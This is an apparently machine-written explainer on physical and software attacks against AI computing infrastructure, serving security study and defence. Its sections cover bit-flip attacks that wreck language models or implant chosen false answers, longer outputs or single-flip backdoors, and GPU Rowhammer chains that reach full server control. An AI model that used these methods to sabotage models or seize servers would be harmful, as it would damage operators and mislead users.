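# Attacks on the hardware and software that neural-network AI runs on

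## What does a neural-network AI run on, and what counts as disabling it?

A neural network is a large mathematical function. Learned numbers called weights determine what it does. Chatbots, image generators and the driving systems of some cars are neural networks. Running one requires memory chips that hold the weights, processors that do the arithmetic, software that feeds them data, and a building or vehicle that supplies power and cooling. Together, these are the network's computing substrate. An attacker who wants to stop an AI or make it work badly can attack the substrate without sending the network a deceptive question or picture.

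### What the machine computes

Most of the work is matrix multiplication. One layer of the network takes a list of $D$ numbers, $x$, and a table of weights, $W$, with $D$ rows and $F$ columns. It produces $F$ new numbers, each of them a weighted sum of the old ones:

$$y_j = \sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i W_{ij}$$

That takes $D \times F$ multiplications and nearly as many additions, or about $2DF$ operations. The layer then applies a simple nonlinear function to the results and passes them to the next layer. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the Google DeepMind textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a model as effectively a collection of such matrix multiplications, and gives the speed of one NVIDIA H100 as roughly a million billion operations per second. The H100 is a GPU, a type of processor first built for graphics. GPUs suit neural networks because the sums do not depend on one another,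 so thousands of them can run at once.

Training is the process that finds the weights. They start as random numbers. A program runs the network on examples, measures its error $L$, works out for each weight $w$ how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the final weights are saved to a file. Inference means using that file to produce outputs without changing it. The difference matters to an attacker because an error during training can alter the weights and so affect every later copy, whereas an error during inference affects the outputs of one machine for as long as the error lasts.

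### One request, from the text box to the power grid

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the app sends it as an HTTP request, the kind of message a browser sends to fetch a web page. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) divides the system that receives the request into a router, a runtime and hardware. The router passes the request to one of many workers, chosen to spread the load evenly. In the large services that *Vesta* (2026) describes, each group of GPUs behind the router holds its own copy of the model.

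The runtime is the program that gives those GPUs their work. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* follows a request through vLLM, an open-source runtime. The program checks the request, cuts the text into tokens (fragments of words, each with a number) and puts it in a queue. A scheduler picks the requests for the next step, and the runtime copies their data from the server's main memory to the GPU. The GPU then runs the whole network once and produces a score for every possible next token. The runtime uses the scores to draw one token, appends it to the answer and starts again, until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The GPU keeps intermediate results for each conversation in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. This cache is large. *Vesta* reports 10 GB for a single request of 64,000 tokens on one model.

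Frameworks such as PyTorch, libraries of numerical routines, and the driver, through which the operating system controls the GPU, sit between the runtime and the chip. *LLM-Emu* (2026) places the runtime between the web interface above and routines such as FlashAttention below. If one of those routines returns a wrong number, the software above it normally uses it anyway.

Before the service opens for business, the weights travel from main memory into the GPU's own memory, as *Oneiros* (2025) sets out, and there they stay. For each new token the GPU reads them all again. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 GB at two bytes each. NVIDIA gives its current Rubin GPU 288 GB of memory and a reading speed of 19.2 TB per second, so one pass through those weights takes about seven milliseconds. A damaged weight in such a model therefore enters the calculation of every token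 until somebody reloads the file. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, which limits the effect.)

One rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 conventional processors. The GPUs have 20.7 TB of memory in total, and the links between them are fast enough for software to spread a single model across the whole rack. The rack turns its electricity into heat, and *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, sizes its liquid cooling at 227 kW, about the output of a hundred electric kettles running continuously. Liquid runs through plates on the chips and carries the heat to cooling towers. NVIDIA estimates 40,000 GPUs for a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW for each GPU and its share of everything else. A site that size depends on a power grid or its own power station, and batteries and generators can only cover temporary interruptions.

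### What the loss of one part does

A chatbot with replicas in many places is hard to stop by breaking hardware. *FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when one GPU fails. Large models do not fit on a single GPU, so operators split every matrix multiplication across a group, and one failure can halt the whole group, which in current systems can mean 72 GPUs. The software can reload the lost weights from main memory or disk, but the KV cache is gone, so the remaining GPUs have to recompute every conversation that was in progress. In tests on an eight-GPU server, this recomputation alone took more than 20 seconds. Users on other replicas would notice nothing, except perhaps slower answers if capacity was short. Losing a whole building has the same effects on a larger scale, provided that other sites hold the weights and have spare machines. The master copy of the weights,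 the software that every worker installs, and the router in front of the replicas are therefore weaker points, because all the replicas share them.

Training is more easily disrupted. The GPUs work in step, exchanging results after each batch of data before any of them continues, so a single failed GPU can halt the whole job. *MoFa* (2025) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) estimates a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. Recovery takes up to ten minutes, because every GPU has to reconnect and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run. That can leave only eight minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44%. Meta's remedy is to divide the cluster into replicas of several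 thousand GPUs each, so that the working replicas can continue while the failed one restarts. This cuts the stall to three minutes and raises the share of useful time to 80%.

An attacker who breaks one component of a conventional training run stops a very large machine, but only briefly. *FailBench* (2026) calls failure at this scale routine, and operators have built their procedures around it. The run restarts from its last checkpoint and loses only the work done since then. An attacker who wants to do lasting harm has to go further, for example by destroying the checkpoints or introducing an error that is saved into them before anyone notices.

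A network running on a chip in a vehicle has no replica to take over if it fails, and no router to redirect work to one. Its hardware also differs from the machines that trained it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes how developers shrink models to fit such devices, often by storing each weight with fewer digits. A 20-second stall that would irritate a chatbot user could kill someone in a moving car, and *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) names autonomous driving as a case where failure to decide on demand does real harm. Designers can add a second computer or a simple fallback that brings the car to a halt. The damage is also limited to one car, unless it came through a software update or chip design that the whole fleet shares.

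### Wrong or stopped, silent or obvious

An availability attack stops or slows a system, while an integrity attack leaves it running but makes its results wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the loss of availability as a disruption of "timely and reliable access" to a system's services, so a chatbot that takes ten minutes to answer has lost availability. NIST counts an integrity violation only when the output matches what the attacker wants. That is too strict for sabotage of the hardware and software an AI runs on, since random output may serve a saboteur as well as any chosen answer. An integrity attack can also lead to an outage, because an operator who sees the chatbot produce gibberish will take it offline.

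Some attacks are harder to notice than others. An availability attack is obvious when the building loses power, and so is an integrity attack when the model outputs gibberish. But people may not notice that a model gives slightly worse medical advice than last week, or that a training run has become 5% slower. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 faults that made training jobs hang, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. When the hardware instead returned wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption, finding the cause took from several hours to several days.

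An AI is disabled when it cannot do its job, either because it no longer runs or because its output is too poor to use. How far partial damage disables it depends on what it is used for. Halving a service's speed disables it for a surgeon who needs an answer now, but barely impairs it for someone summarising old emails.

Three better-known threats fall outside this subject because they leave the hardware and software working as built. Misleading inputs cause an intact network to give wrong answers, poisoned training data causes it to learn the wrong thing, and theft of the weights exposes a secret but leaves the original intact. NIST's taxonomy covers these threats and leaves attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity. Smith and Ingram make the same distinction, and argue that cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematically crafted inputs, provided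 the attacker already has access to the system, which is a large condition.

The line between attacks through inputs and attacks on the substrate is not strict, because an attack can start as an input and end by damaging the substrate. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, sketch a chain in which a crafted prompt triggers a bug in a software library, the bug makes the machine access certain rows of memory repeatedly, and the electrical disturbance changes weights in the neighbouring rows. Tampering directly with finished weights also counts as an attack on the hardware and software, even where the result resembles that of poisoned data.

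### The routes and what each one needs

Attacks differ most in the access they require. Banerjee and colleagues rank attackers in four grades: a remote user, someone with administrator's control over the software, someone who can issue commands to the hardware and read its counters (often by renting space on the same machine), and someone with physical access to the hardware. Physical access is common outside data centres, where the device's owner may be untrusted. Lee and colleagues add people in chip design and manufacture, who can insert a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious circuit. A carefully designed trojan activates so rarely that factory tests miss it.

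Rowhammer is the disturbance of neighbouring memory rows in the chain above. It causes bit flips, which change a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Fault injection means forcing an error in a chip, for example with a dip in its supply voltage, a laser or an electromagnetic probe. It usually requires physical access, though Lee and colleagues cite remote versions on programmable chips that several customers share.

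| Route | Access the attacker needs | Reach | Reversible? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer bit flips | Ability to run a program on the machine that holds the memory | The weights or data in that memory | Yes, by reloading | Laboratory demonstration |
| Fault injection | Usually physical contact or close range | One device | Usually, by a restart or reload | Laboratory demonstration |
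| Hardware trojan | A place in chip design or manufacture | Every chip with the altered design | Rarely; the owner must replace the chip | Laboratory demonstration and simulation |
| Sabotaged software or weight files | An account with the operator, or control of something the operator downloads | Every machine that installs it | Yes, from clean copies, but the lost training time is gone | Incidents |
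| Disruption of power or cooling | Control of the supply or of the building's control systems, or of enough computers to swing the load | A hall or a site | Mostly, unless equipment burns out | Simulation, and inference from accidental outages |
| Drone or missile strike | A weapon within range | One building or several | Data yes, if copies exist elsewhere; the building needs repair | Incidents, in 2026 |
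| Intentional electromagnetic interference (a non-nuclear source at short range) | A strong transmitter near the equipment | Nearby electronics | Often, by a restart; damaged parts need replacement | Inference from other equipment |
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse (from a nuclear explosion tens of kilometres up or higher) | A nuclear weapon and a missile | A region or a continent | Partly; it depends on the grid and on spare parts | Simulation, and inference from other equipment |

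The kinds of evidence differ in weight. An incident shows that a route works outside the laboratory, though the targets may have been poorly defended. A laboratory demonstration shows that the physics works on a real device, but often under conditions the researchers arranged. The reversibility column assumes that someone has found the damage. Reloading the weights repairs a flipped bit in minutes, but an operator has no reason to reload them before noticing a problem.

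## How can one changed bit ruin a neural network?

The 140 GB of weights in Llama-3.1-70B contain more than a trillion bits. Changing one of them would usually have no effect a user would notice, but changing certain bits could, even one at a time, turn the model's output into nonsense. Which bits matter depends on how the computer stores each number and what the network does with it.

### One weight in sixteen bits

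Computers usually store weights in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign bit $s$, an exponent $e$ and a fraction $f$, and its value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-\text{bias}} \times (1+f)$$

The bias is a fixed number that lets the format express small values as negative powers of two. In the 16-bit format FP16, the exponent has five bits, the fraction has ten, and the bias is 15. A weight of 0.02 is about $2^{-6} \times 1.28$, so its stored exponent is 9, or 01001 in binary. If the leading 0 flips to 1, the exponent becomes 25 and the weight becomes $2^{10} \times 1.28$, or about 1,311, which is 65,536 times its original value. If the last bit of the fraction had flipped instead, the weight would have changed by less than a thousandth of its value.

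Nearly every weight is vulnerable to this, because the leading exponent bit is 0 in any FP16 number between −2 and 2, and trained weights rarely lie outside that range.

BF16, another 16-bit format common on AI chips, has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. It covers about the same range as the older 32-bit format, FP32, but with fewer digits of precision. Flipping the leading exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by $2^{128}$, so 0.02 becomes about $6.8 \times 10^{36}$. The same flip turns a weight between 1 and 2 into infinity or an invalid value.

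Eight-bit integers (INT8) have no exponent, so a flipped bit affects them very differently. Converting weights to this kind of format is called quantisation. A typical scheme divides the largest weight in a layer by 127 to get a step size, $\Delta$, and stores each weight as a whole number of steps from −128 to 127. If the largest weight is 0.5, a step is about 0.004 and our weight of 0.02 becomes the integer 5. The leading bit stands for −128 steps, so flipping it turns 5 into −123, which represents a weight of about −0.48. That is a large change for this weight, but the layer already contains weights of that size.

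### How the error spreads

In the formula from the previous section, the damaged weight $W_{ij}$ directly affects only one output, $y_j$, where it multiplies the input $x_i$. If that input is 0.5, its contribution to $y_j$ rises from 0.01 to about 655, while the layer's other outputs stay at, say, around 1. The next layer then uses $y_j$ in all of its sums. With weights of about 0.02, each sum gains or loses about 13 from $y_j$, which can easily outweigh everything else in it. The numbers in later layers then depend mostly on the damaged weight and hardly at all on the network's input. An image classifier in this state tends to give every picture the same label.

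The nonlinear function between layers can block the error or let it through. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a huge negative $y_j$ becomes zero but a huge positive one reaches the next layer.

Language models usually also rescale the numbers passed between layers to keep their typical size constant. In a list of 4,096 numbers of about 1, a single value of 655 raises the root mean square from 1 to about 10. Rescaling then shrinks all the other numbers, which carry the useful signal, to about a tenth of their proper size. In BF16, the damaged value can also grow past the largest number the format can hold and become infinite. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN. The program may then stop with an error, which makes the fault obvious.

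### Testing every bit

Neural networks had a reputation for tolerating damage, since engineers can delete many weights or add a little noise without losing much accuracy. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, tested that reputation on 19 image classifiers. They flipped bits in software, one at a time, and measured the relative accuracy drop:

$$\text{RAD} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

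The researchers counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits caused accuracy to drop by more than 10%. In eight small networks that read handwritten digits, they tested every bit of every weight. This would have taken 942 days on VGG16, an image network with 138 million weights. In the larger networks, they therefore tested only the bits most likely to do damage, and in the largest, only a sample of 20,000 weights.

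In most of the networks, 40–50% of the weights were vulnerable. According to the paper's introduction, all 19 contained weights whose corruption reduced accuracy by more than 90%, though its abstract claims this only for "most" of them. The damage came mainly from flipped exponent bits. When the researchers replaced ReLU in one network with a function that lets negative numbers through, the share of vulnerable weights rose from 50% to 99%, as one would expect if ReLU had been blocking the negative spikes.

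These networks used 32-bit weights. If each vulnerable weight has just one dangerous bit, about one random flip in 65 does serious harm. An attacker who can't choose which bit to flip may therefore still succeed by trying repeatedly. Hong and colleagues also simulated a cloud server on which an attacker uses Rowhammer against another customer's model. Single flips reduced the model's accuracy by up to 99%, even when the attacker knew nothing about the model.

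### Using gradients to choose the bits

Flipping bits at random usually does little damage to a network whose weights are stored as integers. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and its accuracy fell by 0.6%. When they chose which bits to flip, 13 flips out of 93 million bits cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is what random guessing would score.

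To choose, they ran the logic of training backwards: they calculated how the error $L$ responds to each weight, as training does, but looked for changes that make the error rise. In an 8-bit weight, bit $i$ is worth $2^i$ steps of size $\Delta$ (with a minus sign for the leading bit), so the error's sensitivity to that bit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \pm\, 2^i \,\Delta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

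A bit ranks high if flipping it changes its weight a lot and the error depends strongly on that weight. Each bit can flip only one way, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so a flip helps the attacker only if that change increases the error.

Gradients describe the effect of small changes, but flipping a leading bit makes a large one, so the method treats the ranking as a shortlist. It tests the best candidate in each layer by running the network, keeps the flip that raises the error most, and ranks everything again for the damaged network. The attacker does this on their own copy of the network. The search requires the weights and a small batch of images but no correct labels, because the undamaged network's outputs can be used instead.

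Rakin and colleagues flipped bits in simulation, where any bit can be flipped. In real memory, only some cells can flip, and a cell is useful only if it flips in the direction the attacker needs. *DeepHammer* (2020) built this limit into the search. The attacker first records which cells can flip on the machine, and the search then skips any weight bit that no available cell can change in the required direction.

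### One flip in a language model

Language models have hundreds of times as many weights as ResNet-18, and for some years it was unclear whether the same methods would work on them. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, report that a single flip is often enough. They tested seven open models, whose weights anyone can download, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights each. In BF16, one flip took every model to 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and to 0% on a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative. Guessing would score 25% and 50%, so the damaged models had apparently stopped producing usable answers. In 8-bit form, one flip brought the score below the guessing level in 11 of 14 cases, and the other three took three to seven flips. Each score is based on 100 questions and the best of three runs, so the results show the effect of a well-chosen flip rather than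 a typical one.

SBFA considers a bit flip only if the new value lies between the smallest and largest weights already in that layer. In a layer ranging from −1 to 1, it would reject a flip that turns an FP16 weight of 0.5 into 32,768, but accept one that turns it into −0.5. It then ranks each weight by its gradient times the largest change a permitted flip can make. The restriction hides the damage and avoids the infinities that would crash the program.

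It is surprising that such an ordinary-looking weight can do so much harm. A plausible explanation comes from Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, who build their attack on a known peculiarity of language models: a few of the numbers flowing between layers are far larger than the rest. Suppose one of them is 300. Changing the weight that multiplies it from 0.5 to −0.5 shifts the sum by 300, and the error then spreads much as it does from an oversized weight. They score each weight in the most exposed layer by its size times the strength of the input it receives,

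$$|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert x_i \rVert$$

and then try out the leading candidates. This takes no gradients and about half the memory that a gradient search needs.

SBFA requires the attacker to know the victim's exact weights, while the attack in *Invisible Hands* requires only the architecture and a public model that shares it, on the theory that the weak spots survive when a hospital or bank adapts a public model to its own work. Flipping between one and 16 bits made six 8-bit models write incoherently and answer exam questions at about the level of guessing. A single flip lowered the MMLU score of a 4-bit Llama-2-7B from 39.5% to 23.5%. But in most of the reported tests, Almalky and colleagues found the bits with one set of questions and measured the damage on others, in the same model. This is good evidence that the attacker doesn't need the victim's data, but weaker evidence that the attacker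 doesn't need the victim's weights, because adapting a model changes its weights.

### Wrong answers, endless answers and hidden triggers

A model that writes gibberish would soon be taken out of service, so Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, designed a less noticeable attack that makes a model answer two particular questions falsely but otherwise work. Their search for bits to flip tries to raise the probability of the false answer while limiting the damage to answers on unrelated questions. After four bit flips, the 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison as the first US president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain, but still solved 81% of a set of school maths problems. The attack took 3 to 14 flips across three models and two number formats. The main results give no scores for undamaged models, so it is hard to judge how much worse the models became at other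 tasks.

Plausible false answers were easier to implant. Harrison was a president and Chimborazo is a mountain, so the model already gave these answers some probability, and a small change was enough to make it output them. Making it answer with two names unrelated to the questions, Sakiko (a Japanese name) and Mount Anon, took 32 flips in the BF16 version of the same model and did more damage to its other abilities.

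TFL also includes a Rowhammer set-up on real memory. The researchers found about 5.5 million bits that would flip on a machine with two 4 GB modules of DDR3, an older type of memory now largely out of use. They also tried a newer DDR4 module. If the count covers both DDR3 modules, about one bit in 12,500 could flip. However, the machine's 8 GB could not have held any of the three models in BF16, and the paper does not report how often the physical flips succeeded or which of its scores, if any, came from them. The set-up therefore makes a hardware attack more plausible but does not quite demonstrate one.

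*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines Qwen and DeepSeek models stored as single files in the GGUF format. Yan's team searched for bits that, when flipped, would make a model state falsehoods, reason badly or produce harmful replies. Average accuracy was 5% after they flipped the bits chosen for harmful replies, compared with 57% after random flips. They also report that flipping a chosen bit in the memory of a running 1.5-billion-weight model cut its accuracy from 73.5% to zero.

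That last result needs independent confirmation. The paper reports more than 60,000 "flips" for one target bit, so it is unclear what it means by a flip. It says the attacker needs no administrator's rights, yet one of the methods it lists involves loading a module into the operating system's kernel, which normally requires those rights. The comparison with random bits is also hard to interpret, because the set-up is described in units of 500 flips, although the study is about single flips.

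*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes a model's answers longer. It targets mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers compared the experts active when a model produced its end token with those active the rest of the time. In several models, they found a small group of experts associated with the end token. Flipping a few bits in the router makes it skip those experts, and the model then tends to keep writing until it hits the length limit. Users who pay by the token pay for the extra text, and the GPUs have less time for other users. This is an availability attack, although it works by altering weights.

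Suppressing each expert took three bit flips, and the researchers suppressed between 2 and 40 experts, for a total of about 6 to 120 flips. When they suppressed 25 experts in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, its answers became 2.8 to 6.6 times as long, while its accuracy at sorting news stories fell only from 80% to 79%. Suppressing four experts lengthened its answers by 9–37%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite often produced far longer output, but under the broader version of the attack its language broke down and its accuracy on news stories fell from 81% to 16%, so users would soon have complained. Lin and colleagues say they did not flip bits on live hardware. They also note that if a service runs several copies of the router, an attacker would have to make the same flips in each one, unless the attacker could corrupt a shared copy from which they all load.

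| Study | Models | Flips | Effect | What the attacker must have | Real memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBFA, Guo and colleagues | Seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, 1.7–14 billion weights | 1 in BF16; 1–7 in 8-bit | Scores of 0% in BF16 | The exact weights and sample questions | No |
| *Invisible Hands*, Almalky and colleagues | Six Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek models, 7–13 billion | 1–16 in 8-bit; 1–24 in 4-bit | Incoherent text, exam scores near guessing | The architecture and a public model that shares it | No |
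| TFL, Guo and colleagues | Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, 8–14 billion | 3–14 | Chosen false answers to two questions | The exact weights and a place on the same machine | Set-up on DDR3 and DDR4; success rate not given |
| GGUF study, Yan and colleagues | Qwen and DeepSeek models, 1.5–70 billion | 1 claimed | Falsehoods, poor reasoning or harmful replies | The model file and an account on the machine | Claimed for one 1.5-billion-weight model |
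| Groundhog, Lin and colleagues | Mixtral, Phi-3.5-MoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B | 3 per expert | Much longer answers | The exact weights and a place on the same machine | No |

A single bit flip can also plant a backdoor, which leaves a network working normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger. OneFlip, an attack developed by researchers at George Mason University, does this to networks with 32-bit weights. Johnivan (2025) reports in *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* that the attacker needs access to the model and must run a program on the same physical machine. One of the researchers, Qiang Zeng, thinks someone with moderate resources and a lot of technical skill could carry out the attack. The researchers conclude in their paper that "while the theoretical risks are non-negligible, the practical risk remains low."

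### Does a larger network tolerate more damage?

It seems reasonable to expect that one weight among billions can't matter much, and there is some evidence for this when the damage is scattered. Yan and colleagues found that 5,000 bit flips reduced a 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy to 5%, while a 70-billion-weight model still scored 58%. Part of the larger model's advantage is that the same number of flips is spread over 47 times as many weights.

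Making a network larger does not reliably protect it against flips that an attacker chooses. When Hong and colleagues made one of their digit-reading networks four times as large, the number of vulnerable weights also rose fourfold, from 10,972 to 42,812, so the share stayed at half. Rakin and colleagues found a modest benefit from depth. In five trials on each network, the attack needed a median of 10 flips for a 20-layer network and 18 for a 56-layer one. The language models show no clear trend with size. Guo and colleagues tested the 100 most promising bits in each model and counted how many could, alone, push it below the guessing level on MMLU. In the BF16 versions of Qwen3, they found 53 such bits at 1.7 billion weights, 15 at 4 billion, 38 at 8 billion and 40 at 14 billion.

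A network's many weights help protect it against small, independent errors, which partly cancel out in the sums, but not against a single error large enough to dominate every sum that follows.

The finding that random flips do little damage comes largely from integer models, and it depends on the number format. In BF16, one of each weight's 16 bits is the leading exponent bit, and flipping it makes almost any weight astronomically large. Sixteen random flips have about a 64% chance of hitting at least one such bit, whatever the model's size, so a large BF16 model has no special protection against random flips. Some hits would do no harm, such as one in a weight that belongs to a word nobody uses.

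The evidence comes from models much smaller than the largest systems. The biggest model in SBFA has 14 billion weights. Companies keep the weights of their leading commercial models secret, so an outsider would have to steal them before running the same search.

### Limiting what a flip can do

Quantisation, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits, removes the most dangerous bits. Hong and colleagues used it to cut the vulnerable share from 50% to 1–2% in one digit-reading network. But Rakin and colleagues had already targeted quantised networks, because earlier attacks had concentrated on floating-point ones, and their search found harmful combinations among the remaining bits. Going below eight bits added little further protection. Ruining small image networks took 6 to 31 bit flips with eight-bit weights and 7 to 50 with four-bit weights.

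Quantised language models also tend to keep some numbers in floating point. The library that Guo and colleagues used converts the large tables of weights to integers but leaves small tables, such as those used for rescaling, in 16-bit floating point because they take up little memory. When the search could also target these small tables, one flip was enough in all 14 cases.

Another defence is to cap the numbers passing between layers. ReLU6, a version of ReLU that never outputs more than 6, would turn the 655 in the earlier example into 6. In AlexNet, an early image network, it reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 47% to 3%. Using ReLU6 often requires retraining the network from scratch, and it may suit language models less well, because even undamaged ones depend on a few very large numbers. Checking the weights for values outside the normal range takes less work, but the SBFA and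 TFL attacks choose flips that pass such a check.

Operators could instead give extra protection to the weights that matter most. This makes an attack harder, but by very different amounts. When Guo and colleagues barred TFL from changing Qwen3-8B's last layer, the number of flips it needed rose from 3 to 17 in the 8-bit version, but only from 4 to 5 in BF16. In Mistral-7B, *Invisible Hands* needed more flips each time the weights it had found were protected. In Llama-3.1-8B, SBFA still found 18 single flips that reduced accuracy to near zero after the part of the network containing most of the fatal bits was excluded. Checking all the weights against a stored hash would remove the need to guess which ones matter, since any flip changes the hash, however ordinary the new value looks.

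## Can an attacker change those bits on a real GPU?

Most of the studies in the previous section flipped bits in simulation. An attacker can flip them in hardware on some graphics cards, using Rowhammer. A group at the University of Toronto produced eight flips in 2025 and tens of thousands in 2026, all on workstation cards. The GPUs in large AI data centres mostly use a different kind of memory, HBM, and the same methods have so far produced no flips in it.

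### How a memory cell loses its bit

GPU memory is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a microscopic capacitor. A full capacitor might stand for 1 and an empty one for 0. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to read and rewrite every bit at short intervals. This process, called refresh, reaches every row of memory within 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the type used on many workstation cards.

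The cells sit in rows of one or two kilobytes. To read a single number, the chip has to open the whole row and copy it into a buffer. Each opening drains a little charge from the rows on either side, which the next refresh normally restores. But a program that opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes can drain a weak cell in a neighboring row until it reads as the opposite bit. The program never writes to the row it damages. It accesses only the attacker's own memory, so the usual checks on who may read or write an address don't block it.

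The problem has grown as memory cells have shrunk. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of openings needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones.

Since DDR4, manufacturers have built a defence called target row refresh into memory chips. The chip keeps a short list of rows that programs open unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. Because the list is short, an attacker can push the row used in the attack off it by opening enough other rows.

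### Why a triple error can pass for a single one

Error-correcting code (ECC) repairs a flipped bit when a program reads the data. For example, a small code uses seven bits, numbered 1 to 7, of which four hold data and three are check bits. When the memory stores them, it sets the check bits so that combining the position numbers of all the 1s with XOR gives 0. XOR (written ⊕) compares binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ. If the bit at position 5 later flips, the result becomes 5, which is the position of the bit to flip back.

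Two flips defeat this scheme. With errors at positions 3 and 5, the sum is

$$3 \oplus 5 = 011 \oplus 101 = 110 = 6$$

and the circuit would "repair" bit 6, which was fine. The memory therefore stores an eighth bit that makes the total number of 1s even. One flip makes the total odd, while two flips leave it even. A nonzero sum with an even total means that two bits are wrong, and since the circuit has no way to find which two, it reports an uncorrectable error. A code of this kind corrects one error and detects two.

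Now suppose that bits 3, 5 and 7 all flip. The total is odd, and the sum is

$$3 \oplus 5 \oplus 7 = 1$$

which is exactly what a single error at position 1 would produce. The circuit flips bit 1, counts a successful correction, and passes on data with four wrong bits instead of three. In longer codes some triple errors point to a position that doesn't exist, and the circuit can report those, but the rest go through as repairs.

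### Eight flips on a workstation card

Lin and colleagues overcame two obstacles that had made GPUs look like poor targets for Rowhammer. GPU memory takes about four times as long to respond as CPU memory and is refreshed at least as often, so a program can open a row fewer times between refreshes. They made up for this by running many threads at once. NVIDIA also keeps secret which addresses share a row, so they worked out the layout from small differences in response time.

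The researchers tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, with ECC switched off. They produced eight bit flips across four memory banks, about 1% of the card's memory, with at least one flip in each bank. That was enough to ruin a model, because a flip could land on the leading exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. In each of five image classifiers, a single flip cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, in the worst case from 80% to about 0.1%.

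If the rest of the card is similar, it has around 770 weak cells among some 400 billion. With so few, an attacker can't choose freely which bit to flip. That hardly matters with 16-bit weights, but attacks on 8-bit models need particular bits, which GPUHammer's few flips would rarely have matched.

The attacker also has to be on the same GPU as the victim. Some cloud services let several customers take turns on one GPU. The attacker uses its own share of the memory to find weak cells, then tries to get the victim's weights placed on one of them.

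### From one flip to the whole server

In 2026 three teams showed that a few bit flips can do much more if they hit a page table. Programs on a GPU use virtual addresses, and a page table maps each one to a piece of physical memory. Every program has its own table, which keeps it from accessing other programs' data. NVIDIA's GPUs store these tables in the same memory as everything else.

The attacker flips a bit in an entry of its own table, so that an address that led to its own data now leads to part of the table. The attacker can then write new entries and reach any address on the card. It no longer needs to search for fatal bits, because it can overwrite every weight.

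A GPU's page table can also point to the server's main memory. The IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of main memory a device may use, is supposed to block this. The GDDRHammer and GeForge attacks worked only with the IOMMU off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that this is the default firmware setting. Andrew Kwong, who co-wrote the GDDRHammer paper, describes the result as read and write access to all of the CPU's memory and "complete compromise of the machine."

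*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) got past the IOMMU as well. Even a restricted GPU must be able to write messages to its driver, which runs with the operating system's full privileges. The researchers found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. A false value made the driver overwrite its own data, and a few steps later the attacker had root access, which gives full control of the server. The attacker must also learn certain addresses inside the operating system by other means. The demonstration assumes this is possible, and other research supports that assumption.

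| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000, ECC off | What the attacker gained | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Damage to another user's model | Not involved |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | All GPU memory and control of the server | Off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | All GPU memory and control of the server | On |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | All GPU memory and control of the server | Off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | The same, and some of it with ECC on | On, except for one of two routes with ECC on |

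For an AI service, root access matters more than any single bit flip. It lets the attacker delete the model, alter the files from which the server reloads it, or stop the service. Reloading clean weights would then no longer reliably repair the model.

### What GPUThor did with ECC on

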